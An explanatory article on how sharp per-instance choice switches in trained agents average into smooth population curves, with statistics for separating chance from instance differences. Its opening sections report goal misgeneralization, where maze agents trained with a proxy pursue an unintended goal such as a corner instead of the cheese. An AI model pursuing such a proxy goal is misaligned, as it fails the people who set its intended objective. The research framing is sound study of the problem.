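# Sharp switches in single episodes and smooth averaged choice curves in agent behavior

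## What is a choice curve, and what can make it graded?

A choice curve shows how often an agent picks one of two options as some feature of the situation changes step by step. Neuroscientists draw such curves for animals and call them psychometric curves. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) use one to describe the probability that a mouse chooses the right side at each strength of a visual stimulus. These curves usually climb smoothly from near zero to near one. An experimenter can draw the same kind of curve for an artificial agent, with two goals in place of left and right.

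Each point on a choice curve is an average over many attempts, so agents that behave quite differently can have the same curve. A smooth curve sometimes, but not always, comes from an agent that weighs two goals against each other and favors one slightly more each time the balance shifts.

### Where the two goals come from

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent to make rewarded behavior more likely. The designers choose a reward that matches their intended goal, but a second goal may earn just as much reward in every training situation.

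Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a case from a maze game in which the agent, a mouse, is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is normally placed at random, but during training they always put it in the top-right corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner therefore took the same moves and earned the same reward. When the researchers later moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and ran to the corner. It could still get through a maze, but it used that skill to pursue a goal nobody had intended, which is called goal misgeneralization.

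The reward in this example was correct throughout, which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) treat as central to the idea in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They do not count a plain breakdown as pursuing a wrong goal. For example, when they flipped one agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that must hold for an agent to misgeneralize in this way. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new situations, and there must be a proxy, a goal that is correlated with the intended one during training but not later. Even when both hold, the goal the agent learns depends on what is easy for the network to learn with its training method and, as Shah and colleagues add, on chance factors such as the random numbers used to start training.

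A small number of training situations that separate the goals can make a large difference. In another game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent had to reach a coin that originally lay at the far end of every training level. They found much better behavior once just 2% of the training levels had the coin somewhere else. Real training stops a little short of the best possible score. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that if the share of separating levels is no larger than that shortfall, an agent that chases the proxy everywhere can still score high enough to count as well trained.

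Here, a network that moves a cartoon mouse has a "goal" only in the limited sense used by Shah and colleagues. Behavior is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally or has anything like a desire for it.

### The terms

A conflict test is a test situation in which two candidate goals that training never separated call for different actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formally define a related notion, the "distinguishing" level, in which some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal falls clearly short on the true goal. Moving the cheese does not always create a conflict. If the cheese sits on the only path to the corner, the mouse reaches it whichever goal it pursues, so the run can't be used to tell the two goals apart. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling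 a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, therefore look for a "decision square", where the agent has to choose between the way to the cheese and the way to the corner.

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state the agent observes. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning, distinguishes deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, from stochastic policies, which assign probabilities to several actions, written π(a | s) for action a in state s. For an agent with a handful of possible moves, the network typically computes a score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. Under a stochastic policy, the software then draws a move at random according to those probabilities, so two attempts at the same maze can end differently even if the mouse hasn't changed.

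Language models work in much the same way. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampling step picks one, so the same prompt can produce different text on different occasions, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out. But a stochastic policy can still be close to deterministic in the choice that matters. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models had instructions to choose between two actions with stated, unequal probabilities. When Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 reasoned before answering, each picked the likelier action in all 3,840 replies.

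An instance is one fully specified test situation, such as a maze with its walls, start and cheese in place, or an exact prompt. An episode, or run, is one complete attempt by the agent at one instance. The swept factor, written λ, is the quantity the experimenter varies step by step, such as the distance from the mouse to the cheese.

With these in hand there are two curves to keep apart. The population curve gives, at each value of λ, the share of episodes over many instances in which the agent pursues goal A. The instance curve belongs to a single instance. The experimenter holds everything else about that maze or prompt fixed, changes only λ, and asks how probable it is at each value that the agent pursues goal A. If there are N instances and the curve of instance i is pᵢ(λ), the population curve is their mean:

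P(λ) = [p₁(λ) + p₂(λ) + … + p_N(λ)] / N

If the mean P(λ) is 0 or 1, every pᵢ(λ) has that same value. We can infer very little about the individual values from a mean near the middle, since a mean of one half could come from N values of one half, equal numbers of zeros and ones, or anything in between.

The switch point is the value of λ at which the agent is equally likely to pursue goal A and goal B. Population curves and instance curves both have a switch point, which for a single instance is called the threshold. Some runs reach neither goal. Leaving them out makes the arithmetic simplest, because the switch point is then where the curve crosses 50%.

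Population curves are easier to collect than instance curves. An instance curve for a maze agent requires either many runs of the same maze at each λ or a calculation from the policy's probabilities. For a language model, an instance curve can take little computation. *Do large language models rank moral values?* labels the two options "1" and "2", so the first token of the answer is the whole choice, and a single pass through the model gives its probability.

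Most published numbers are pooled. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 100 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, one target shape at a time, and then put each agent into mazes with two shapes. For each of 276 pairs of shapes, they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each shape first. They give every shape a score for each agent and model the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which shape the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

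So the scores are a good summary of what each agent tends to do, but they don't establish that it chooses at random in any given maze. The 100 episodes are spread over generated mazes, so a share of 73% could come from an agent with a 73% chance of going to A in every maze, or from one that always goes to A in 73 mazes and always to B in the other 27. The logistic formula fits both equally well, although it looks like a description of an agent that weighs A against B and then picks at random.

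### Three readings of a graded curve

Take the mouse at a value of λ where half of all episodes end at the cheese.

On the weighing reading, the mouse chooses at random in each maze, with odds that follow the relative pull of the two goals. In every maze, moving the cheese closer makes the mouse slightly more likely to choose it. The population curve is graded because each instance curve is graded.

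The mixture reading also involves chance, but here chance determines which goal the mouse pursues for the whole episode. The mouse may seek the cheese from start to finish in one run and the corner in the next run of the same maze, and λ changes how often each kind of run occurs.

On the averaging reading, chance plays almost no part. Each maze has a sharp threshold in λ, with the mouse going to the cheese on every run on one side and to the corner on every run on the other. The thresholds differ between mazes because of features the experimenter did not control, perhaps the layout of the walls or the starting position. As λ moves, it passes the thresholds of more mazes, so the share rises gradually.

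| Reading | Do repeated runs of the same instance agree? | Does a single run look committed throughout? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing | No, they split according to the odds | Not necessarily; the agent can change course partway |
| Mixture | No, they split between the two goals | Yes |
| Averaging | Yes, except right at the threshold | Yes |

The last column helps only when a run has several steps at which the agent could change its choice. If a single move or token determines the choice, weighing and mixture look the same to an outside observer.

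Ashwood and colleagues compared two accounts, similar to the last two readings, of why mice sometimes get easy trials wrong. In the older account, the mouse in effect flips a biased coin on every trial to decide whether to attend to the stimulus. In the newer one, it settles into one of three strategies and stays there for tens or hundreds of trials. Their example of the newer model produces a psychometric curve indistinguishable from the older model's, so they needed the order of the trials to separate the two. The three-strategy model predicted choices better for all 37 mice in the main experiment. One of those mice was right 80% of the time overall, but its accuracy was 90% in its attentive strategy and about 60% in each of the other two, in which it favored one side. The parallel with the mixture reading is loose, because a mouse carries its strategy from one trial to the next, whereas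 in the mixture reading the goal can change with every new episode.

*Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* (Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues, 2024) is the closest case of averaging. Its 152 rats heard clicks from the left and the right and had to go to the side with more of them. A rat's previous choice, and whether it had paid off, shifted its threshold on the next trial. When all the trials are pooled, the errors look random, even though the record of previous trials partly explains them. On average, only about 17% of the lapses varied with the previous trial. The rest may have been real noise, or may have had a cause that nobody measured.

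The general warning about averaged curves is much older. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn categories, credits the psychologist William Estes with pointing out that a mean curve can arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. Estes was writing about learning curves, but the same is true of averaged choice curves.

Both readings can apply to the same agent. Thresholds may differ between mazes while the switch within each maze is also slightly soft, so that the mouse is predictable in most mazes and erratic in the few where λ is near the threshold. The slope of a graded population curve then comes partly from averaging and partly from chance, and the useful question is how much comes from each. Pooling separately trained networks can also produce a graded curve, because a new random seed alone can change which goal a network prefers (Ramanauskas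 and Şimşek, 2023, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*). Everything from here on concerns one trained network at a time.

Mini and colleagues studied a network trained on mazes with the cheese at the top right. It heads for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others, and they asked whether this depends on the maze or on chance. Suppose the network runs once through each of 100 mazes with the cheese at the same distance, and 50 of the runs end at the cheese. Each maze might be a coin toss, in which case a second round would produce a different 50. Or the network might always go to the cheese in 50 of the mazes and never in the rest. A tester who ran each maze once would record 50% in either case.

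## How can sharp switches average into a smooth curve?

Those 100 runs all had the cheese at one distance. A whole population curve requires varying that distance, λ, which is measured from the mouse to the cheese in tiles of the maze grid. Goal A is the corner, so A becomes more likely as λ increases. In the purest form of the averaging reading, the mouse switches abruptly from the cheese to the corner at a threshold θᵢ in maze i.

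Say there are five mazes, with thresholds of 12, 16, 19, 21 and 27 tiles. When the cheese is 10 tiles away, the mouse goes to it in all five. At 15 tiles the mouse has switched to the corner in one maze, so the share of corner runs is 20%. The share is 60% at 20 tiles, 80% at 25 and 100% at 30. In each maze the probability jumps from 0 to 1, yet the average rises from 0 to 1 over a span of 15 tiles. The average still rises in steps, but with five hundred mazes they would be too small to see.

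For N mazes, the population curve is

P(λ) = (number of mazes with θᵢ < λ) / N

which is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. Its height at λ is the share of mazes that have already switched, and it is steepest where the thresholds are most crowded. Thresholds spread evenly between 10 and 30 tiles give a straight line. Thresholds that follow a bell curve give the familiar S shape.

Any curve that rises from 0 to 1 is the cumulative distribution of some set of thresholds. Averaging mazes that each switch sharply at their own threshold can therefore produce any rising population curve, however smooth. The same curve would result if every maze had that smooth curve individually, so the population curve is not evidence for or against sharp switches.

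Toxicologists have the same problem when they interpret the share of animals that die at each dose of a poison. Probit analysis, a standard method for such data, assumes that each individual has a fixed tolerance and dies once the damage exceeds it, as *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide* explains. The rival view is that all individuals are equally susceptible and which ones die is a matter of chance. *A Method to Predict and Understand Fish Survival Under Dynamic Chemical Stress* describes a hypothetical pulse of poison that kills 50 of 100 fish. Once the survivors have fully recovered, an identical second pulse should kill 25 of them if death is random and none if tolerances are fixed.

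### Adding chance within each maze

An actual agent may not switch so cleanly. Around the threshold there may be a range of distances at which the mouse sometimes goes one way and sometimes the other. A common way to describe such a curve uses Φ, the cumulative normal curve. Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z, so it equals 16% at z = −1, 50% at 0 and 84% at 1. The instance curve is then

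pᵢ(λ) = Φ((λ − θᵢ) / s)

where s, in tiles, measures how soft the switch is. The probability of going to the corner rises from 16% at s tiles below the threshold to 84% at s tiles above it. As s shrinks toward zero, the curve turns into the abrupt switch of the five mazes. Assume that s is the same in every maze and that the thresholds follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ.

The average is easiest to work out by rewriting the instance curve. Φ((λ − θ)/s) is the probability that a random number Z, drawn from the standard bell curve, falls below (λ − θ)/s, or equivalently that θ + sZ falls below λ. The mouse therefore behaves as if each run shifted its threshold by a new random amount sZ and the mouse switched abruptly at the shifted threshold. The network need not work this way, but the probabilities are the same.

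A maze picked at random has the threshold θ = μ + τW, where W is another number from the standard bell curve. P(λ) is therefore the probability that

μ + τW + sZ < λ

W and Z are independent, since one comes from the choice of maze and the other from chance within the run. The sum of two independent normal numbers is itself normal, and its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of their variances, here τ² + s². Hence

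P(λ) = Φ((λ − μ) / √(s² + τ²))

The population curve has midpoint μ and width √(s² + τ²), so we can calculate the sum s² + τ² from it, but not s and τ separately. Chance contributes to s in the weighing and mixture readings, while differences between mazes contribute to τ in the averaging reading.

Three hypothetical agents each have thresholds that average 20 tiles. The first has s = 5 and τ = 0, so its mazes all share one soft threshold. The second has s = 3 and τ = 4. The third has s = 0 and τ = 5, so its switch is perfectly sharp in each maze. All three have a width of 5 tiles, because 3² + 4² = 5². The first two columns of this table give their shared curve, and the other columns give the probability of going to the corner in a single maze whose threshold is 20 tiles.

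| Distance to cheese, λ (tiles) | Share of corner runs over all mazes, for each agent | One maze, s = 5 | One maze, s = 3 | One maze, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 2% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 15 | 16% | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% (the threshold itself) |
| 25 | 84% | 84% | 95% | 100% |
| 30 | 98% | 98% | over 99.9% | 100% |

With the cheese 20 tiles away, the first agent has a 50% chance of going to the corner in every maze, while the third is certain to go one way or the other in practically every maze. The second agent's chance of going to the corner is between 10% and 90% in about two thirds of the mazes, and closer to 0% or 100% in the rest. Running each agent once in each of a million new mazes would estimate the population curve more precisely, but the curve would be the same for all three.

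Because the squares add, the smaller of the two components adds little to the total width. An agent with s = 1 and τ = 4.9 has a population curve of width 5.0, which is practically indistinguishable from the third agent's. The rule also holds without the bell shape. As long as each instance curve rises symmetrically from 0 to 1, the variance of the population curve is the average variance of the instance curves plus the variance of their thresholds.

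Statisticians know this result from studies that follow many patients or survey many groups. *A Transformation Perspective on Marginal and Conditional Models* (2019) gives the averaged slope as the individual slope divided by √(γ² + 1), where γ is τ/s in the notation used here. The individual slope is usually called "subject-specific" and the averaged slope "population-averaged". *Analyzing Incomplete Discrete Longitudinal Clinical Trial Data* notes that the two slopes describe different effects for yes-or-no outcomes but are equal in the classical linear model for continuous outcomes.

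Logistic curves, like the one Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents, flatten in almost the same way. *Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* (2023) gives the population slope as the individual slope divided by √(1 + c²σ²), where c is about 0.59 and σ is the spread of the thresholds multiplied by the individual slope. Suppose each maze has a logistic slope of 1 per tile, so that one tile past its threshold the mouse goes to the corner 73% of the time. If thresholds vary between mazes with a standard deviation of 4 tiles, the population slope is about 0.39, and one tile past the population's switch point the mouse goes to the corner about 60% of the time. If Brown and Young's mazes differ in this way, the gaps between their scores understate how predictable an agent is within a typical maze.

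### What the slope can show

At its switch point, the population curve in the table gains about 8 percentage points per tile. In a single maze, the second agent gains about 13 points per tile, and the third jumps from 0 to 100%. The width √(s² + τ²) is larger than s whenever thresholds vary, which makes the population curve flatter than the typical instance curve. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* gives a similar human example. Five people of different ability make more errors as problems get harder, all at the same rate, and the article presents this as a case where simple averaging is clearly the wrong strategy.

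Comparing slopes between agents is therefore risky. Suppose two researchers test the same network, with s = 3. One uses mazes that are nearly identical apart from the position of the cheese and gets a population curve 3 tiles wide. The other uses more varied mazes, with τ = 4, and gets a curve 5 tiles wide. Someone comparing the two curves could wrongly conclude that the second researcher's agent is less decisive.

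Testing both agents on the same collection of mazes helps, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The spread τ depends on how strongly an agent's threshold responds to features such as wall layout, and one agent's threshold may respond much more than the other's. The comparison is sound only if the thresholds vary equally for both agents, and we can't check that from the population curves.

A steep population curve is much more informative. If the share of corner runs rises from 16% to 84% between 19 and 21 tiles, then √(s² + τ²) is 1 tile, and neither s nor τ can be larger than that. The agent must then switch fairly sharply in each maze and at nearly the same distance in all of them. (This assumes that the corner becomes more likely with distance in every maze. If the effect ran the other way in some mazes, the two groups could partly cancel out.)

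### The dispute over learning curves

Psychologists have long argued about this kind of averaging, mostly in connection with learning. In their version, the trial number takes the place of λ, an animal takes the place of a maze, and the threshold is the trial at which the animal learns the task. In the traditional theory, learning is gradual. Each trial adds a fixed fraction of what remains to be learned, so improvement is fastest at the start and then levels off. Averaged curves often look like this. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, trace doubts about this theory to the 1930s, when Krechevsky insisted on studying the individual animal as an individual.

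In 1956, Estes warned about group curves in general and also gave a rule for recognizing formulas that keep their form under averaging. According to the textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, the rule is that each parameter must stand alone or multiply something that depends only on the horizontal-axis variable. A quadratic, a + bx + cx², meets this rule. The exponential learning curve, a + b·e^(−cx), does not, because c is inside the exponent. Choice curves also fail, since θ and s are both inside Φ. Yet when the thresholds are normally distributed, the average of many normal curves is exactly another normal curve, only wider, so an experimenter could not detect the averaging from its shape.

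In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued that gradual learning in animals is largely an artifact of averaging. Harris (2011) sets out their case in *The acquisition of conditioned responding* before testing it. They proposed that an animal starts to respond when its accumulated evidence about the reward passes a decision threshold, so responding should go from nothing to full strength in one step. If animals that have not yet started responding are equally likely to start on every trial, the average of their steps is exactly the exponential curve of the traditional theory. The average curve is again the cumulative distribution of thresholds, but here the distribution is exponential instead of bell-shaped.

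To look for the steps, they went back to individual records from a variety of conditioning experiments and used an algorithm that finds the trial at which the slope of an animal's running total of responses changes most clearly. They also recommended fitting each record with a Weibull function, a formula that can describe either a slow or a near-vertical rise. In these records, responding in individual animals rose more abruptly than one would expect from a gradual process.

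Harris then applied their methods to his own rats and mostly found gradual learning. He gave 23 rats 360 trials each over 18 days. On each trial a sound or light lasted 30 seconds and ended with a food pellet, and Harris counted how often the rat put its head into the food tray. An exponential curve described the group average almost perfectly. In the 22 rats he could analyze individually, responding took an average of 129 trials to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level. The rise took anywhere from 7 to 357 trials, so a few rats may well have learned in something like a step. The individual records were very noisy, but a gradual curve with a delayed start fitted them as well as the Weibull function did. Harris cites similar results from Kehoe and colleagues (2008), who found that the size of a conditioned eye response grew continuously in individual rabbits.

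Harris also found that the search for steps can create them. When he aligned all the rats' records at the change points chosen by the algorithm and averaged them, responding jumped sharply from one trial to the next, as Morris and Bouton had reported in 2006. But artificial records that he generated from smooth curves plus random noise showed almost the same jump after the same procedure. The algorithm tends to pick places where two neighboring trials happen to differ a lot, so aligning the records there produces a step in the average. The same could easily happen with an agent. If someone ran each maze once at each distance, picked the distance where the outcomes seemed to flip, and aligned the mazes there, the average could show a sharp step even if the agent had quite soft switches.

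A jump can still appear after this kind of check, though. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* reports two experiments in which people had to discover a rule for sorting images into two categories. When Smith and Ell aligned the participants' data at the point where each began a sustained run of good performance, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 96%, mostly between two successive blocks of six trials. To see how much this alignment exaggerates a jump, they simulated 676 learners with known jumps or none. The alignment added almost nothing to jumps as large as those in the real data.

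Newer work tends to find both patterns. In *Revisiting Hebb*, Musfeld and Oberauer (2026) simulated one group whose memory for a repeated list improved gradually and another whose members each learned the list in a single repetition, but at different times. The two groups' averages were almost identical. They then analyzed two real data sets of about 300 people each, one from an earlier study and one newly collected, and estimated when each person began learning and how fast they learned. Learning typically started after a delay and was then steeper than the average suggested, though not necessarily instantaneous. Many people never learned the repeated material.

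In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analyzed 25,280 records from an online brain-training program, each with 500 scores on one task. A single smooth curve accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the averages. Several smooth pieces joined in sequence, each showing gradual improvement, described the individual records better. They interpret the joins as changes of strategy, often with a brief drop in performance before the new strategy improves results.

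The critics were right that a gradual average doesn't establish that individuals learn gradually, though they sometimes do. We should expect the same of trained agents.

One advantage of studying an agent instead of a rat is that an experimenter can put a trained network back at the start of the same maze as often as needed. A rat learns a task for the first time only once, so researchers have to estimate its learning curve from a single noisy record.

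Averaging within a single maze can also smooth its curve. Moore and Kuchibhotla note that researchers often average an animal's performance over a whole session, which hides rapid improvement within it. Similarly, if an experimenter groups cheese distances into bins of five tiles, a maze with a sharp threshold in the middle of a bin will show an intermediate share for that bin, even though the mouse's choice was fully predictable at each distance.

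### What an average is still good for

The point where a population curve crosses 50% is more reliable than the curve's slope. In the example, all three agents cross 50% at 20 tiles, which is the mean threshold in each case. When every switch is sharp, the crossing point is the median threshold, whatever the shape of the distribution. An experimenter can therefore test whether extra training made a network more inclined toward the corner by comparing switch points on the same set of mazes, without first determining how random the network is.

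Averages also suit forecasts about a whole set of cases. If any of the three agents runs once in each of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, with the cheese 25 tiles away, about 840 runs should end in the corner. Animal researchers use group averages for similar reasons. Moore and Kuchibhotla give the example of experiments designed to compare groups to see whether damaging a brain region or altering a gene impairs learning.

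*Combining Information from Multiple Participants* describes Vincent averaging, a way to average curves without flattening them. Researchers mostly use it for response times. Applied to mazes, it finds the distance at which each maze reaches a given probability of a corner run, say 84%, and averages those distances. The ordinary method averages the probabilities at each distance. For the second agent, the 84% point of every maze lies 3 tiles beyond that maze's own threshold, so the averaged point lies 3 tiles beyond the mean threshold. Repeating this at other probabilities gives a curve with s = 3, the true softness of the individual switches. The chapter cautions against using the method by default because it gives unreliable estimates for some kinds of distribution. It also requires a separate curve for each maze, which cannot be estimated from one run at each distance.

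## What does re-running the same instance reveal?

Vincent averaging requires several runs per maze, as does nearly every other method of distinguishing the readings using only outcomes. With one run per maze, even the scatter of the totals doesn't help. At a given distance, let pᵢ be the probability that a run in maze i ends in the corner, and let p̄ be the average of pᵢ over the mazes. One run in a maze picked at random ends in the corner with probability p̄. The number of corner runs in 100 such mazes therefore varies exactly like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p̄, whether every pᵢ equals p̄ or every pᵢ is 0 or 1.

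If a tester records features of the mazes and finds that the wall layout predicts how single runs end, at least that part of the variation isn't chance. Gupta and colleagues explained some of their rats' lapses this way, using the previous trial as the predictor. The remaining variation could be chance, or it could depend on a feature nobody recorded.

Running each maze twice avoids this problem, because the unrecorded features are the same both times. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of a large set of coins, each flipped twice. If heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails are equally common, nearly all the coins must be fair, even though two flips are far too few to judge any one coin. If the coins had different biases, more than half of the pairs would match.

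Two runs of maze i agree with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)², which equals 1 − 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). In the tile example, when the cheese is 20 tiles away, the first agent in effect tosses a fair coin in every maze, so two runs of the same maze agree half the time, while the third agent's runs always agree.

The second agent has s = 3 and τ = 4. Both runs share the maze's threshold, which has variance 16, and each run adds its own random shift, which has variance 9. The two shifted thresholds therefore have a correlation of 16/25 = 0.64. Two normal variables with correlation ρ fall on the same side of their means with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is about 72% here.

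The calculation can also be reversed to find s and τ from measurements. If the population curve is 5 tiles wide, then s² + τ² = 25. If re-runs agree 72% of the time at the switch point, then τ²/(s² + τ²) = 0.64. Solving the two equations gives s = 3 and τ = 4. Running each instance only once could not separate s from τ, however many instances were run, because it gives only the sum s² + τ².

Psychologists call this the double-pass method. Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012), in *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, applied it to 39 people who had to decide whether strings of letters were Dutch words. The first block of 500 strings was repeated as the fiftieth block, for most people several weeks later. The model is the same as in the tile example, except that τ now stands for differences between strings and s for noise inside the person. They estimate that even a perfect model of these people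 could predict only 83–91% of their choices. For rare words, close to 50% of answers were consistent. They also cite an early study by Burgess and Colborne in which the ratio of internal noise to stimulus differences was about 0.75, which happens to be the second agent's ratio of s to τ.

### Splitting the variance

The same idea works at any distance and without bell curves. Score a corner run as 1 and a cheese run as 0. The variance of a single score is p̄(1 − p̄), and it splits into two parts:

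p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ across instances

This holds because the left side equals (p̄ − the mean of pᵢ²) + (the mean of pᵢ² − p̄²). The first bracket is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which comes from chance within instances, and the second is the variance of pᵢ, which comes from differences between them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same split for language models answering test questions, and calls the parts prediction variance and data variance.

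| Agent, at its switch point | Total | Chance within mazes | Differences between mazes | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 5, τ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| s = 3, τ = 4 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 72% |
| s = 0, τ = 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |

For the second agent, differences between mazes account for 44% of the variance in outcomes but 64% of the variance in tiles. Both figures are correct, but they use different units, so anyone who reports such a share should state the unit.

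Agreement between runs is also easy to misread far from the switch point. When the cheese is 30 tiles away, all three agents go to the corner 98% of the time, and two runs agree about 96% of the time even for the first agent. It is more useful to compare agreement with 1 − 2p̄(1 − p̄), the rate expected if every maze had the same probability.

Wang compared language models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2. Temperature controls how evenly a model samples from the possible tokens. Prediction noise dominated the comparisons at 0.8, and data noise dominated at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both settings, so someone with only one answer per question would have seen no difference.

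### Estimating the parts from a few runs

Suppose the mouse goes to the corner in k of K runs of one maze. The obvious estimate of p(1 − p) puts k/K in place of p, but it is too low on average. The unbiased estimate is

k(K − k) / (K(K − 1))

Of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs of runs, k(K − k) disagree. Two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of pairs that disagree, k(K − k)/(K(K − 1)), estimates p(1 − p). For 7 corner runs in 10, this gives 21/90, or 0.233, while the obvious estimate, 0.7 × 0.3, gives 0.21. With K = 1 there are no pairs to compare, so the formula correctly gives 0/0. Averaging the estimate over all the mazes gives the chance part of the variance, and subtracting that from p̄(1 − p̄) gives the part due to differences between mazes.

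With K runs per maze, the obvious estimate is on average only (K − 1)/K of the true value. Adding mazes doesn't fix this, because the error is in the same direction in every maze. Wang drew five answers per question from a mathematics test and estimated the data variance for differences between models. Without a correction for this bias, the estimates were still typically off by 70% with 2,000 questions.

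Some real counts show the size of the effect. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analyzed a benchmark in which 22 language models each attempted 108 tasks with software tools, three times per task. Of 2,286 pairs of a model and a task, 286 succeeded every time, 1,485 failed every time, 267 succeeded once and 248 succeeded twice. The formula gives 1/3 for each mixed pair and 0 for the others, so the chance part is 0.075. Overall success was 23.6%, which makes the total 0.180. Chance within pairs therefore accounts for about 42% of the variance. The uncorrected estimate would have been 28%. (The other 58% includes differences between the 22 models as well as between tasks, so these figures don't describe any one agent.)

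Keeping each maze's result separate also matters. The tester could run all 100 mazes five times and look only at how much the five totals vary. Wang simulated this case with 100 questions and found that the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions.

### Why a few runs make an agent look decided

Plotting a histogram of the raw rates k/K instead of using the formula can mislead when each maze has only a few runs. With one run per maze, every rate is 0 or 1, so the histogram has two peaks and nothing between them, even for an agent that tosses a fair coin in every maze. A few more runs reduce the problem but don't remove it.

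Two new hypothetical agents, X and Y, are each at their switch point. Agent X always goes to the cheese in a quarter of the mazes, always goes to the corner in another quarter, and tosses a fair coin in the rest. Agent Y has a 15% chance of going to the corner in half of the mazes and an 85% chance in the other half. After two runs of each maze, the share of runs ending at the corner is 0 in about 37% of mazes, one half in about 25%, and 1 in about 37% for each agent. Both agents therefore look decided in most mazes, even though agent Y's choice is partly random in every maze.

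Ten runs per maze would separate agents X and Y, because all ten would agree in about 50% of X's mazes but only about 20% of Y's. Tian and colleagues prove that t flips per coin give information only about the first t moments of the distribution of biases, meaning the averages of p, p², and so on up to the t-th power. Two runs per maze therefore give the mean and variance of the pᵢ, which is all the decomposition requires, but determining the shape of the distribution takes more runs.

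Biologists have found a false pair of peaks like this in single-cell data. Cells can often assemble the RNA copy of a gene in two versions, and early measurements suggested that each cell makes almost exclusively one or the other. Buen Abad Najar, Yosef and Lareau (2020) found in *Coverage-dependent bias creates the appearance of binary splicing in single cells* that this pattern comes almost entirely from technical limitations, particularly how little RNA the method reads per cell.

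### Sweeping one instance

An experimenter can also use one maze, move only the cheese, and run the mouse once at each distance in turn. Suppose the threshold is about 20 tiles and the cheese is placed at every whole distance from 10 to 30. An agent with a sharp threshold changes its choice once across these runs. On average, an agent with s = 3 changes its choice about 3.4 times, and one with s = 5 about 5.5 times.

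This design measures both the threshold and the softness of an individual maze. It can work with a single run at each distance, because neighboring distances act as near-repeats of each other. But the steps between distances have to be small compared with s. With steps of ten tiles, even a fairly soft agent will often seem to switch cleanly.

It is harder to change nothing except λ. Moving the cheese one tile may put it behind a different wall or bring it closer to the corner, and changing a number in a prompt can change how the text divides into tokens. These side effects may make a perfectly predictable agent's instance curve go up and down, so that its choice switches back and forth as λ changes. Repeating the sweep distinguishes this from randomness, because a predictable agent reproduces the same irregular pattern every time, while a random agent's pattern changes.

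### A threshold for every instance

An analyst who has a few runs at various distances in each of many mazes can fit one regression to all the runs. The model is the one from the tile example, with a separate threshold θᵢ for each maze and one softness s shared by all mazes. The regression estimates s and the thresholds' mean μ and spread τ by finding the values that make the observed runs most probable. Separating s from τ requires more than one run per maze, but the runs can be at different distances rather than exact repeats.

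Fitting every θᵢ freely, without the bell curve, makes the agent look too decisive when there are few runs per maze. Each θᵢ shifts to fit that maze's chance results, so the estimate of s is too small. Harris found much the same problem when aligning records at their apparent change points. With plenty of runs, one can even fit a separate softness for each instance. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) fits a position and a width to each question in six benchmarks, using up to 20 responses per model and question. The errors in both, measured against the fits to all 20 responses, shrank as the number of responses rose from 5 to 15.

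Runs take time and money, so a tester has to choose between testing more mazes and running each one more times. This table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for 1,000 runs of the second agent at its switch point.

| Mazes × runs of each | Error in the share of corner runs | Error in the agreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.6 | no estimate |
| 500 × 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
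| 200 × 5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 × 10 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Running as many mazes as possible once each is best for estimating the population curve alone. For estimating the agreement, two to ten runs per maze work about equally well. Using more runs within that range also gives some information about individual mazes, but makes the population curve less certain.

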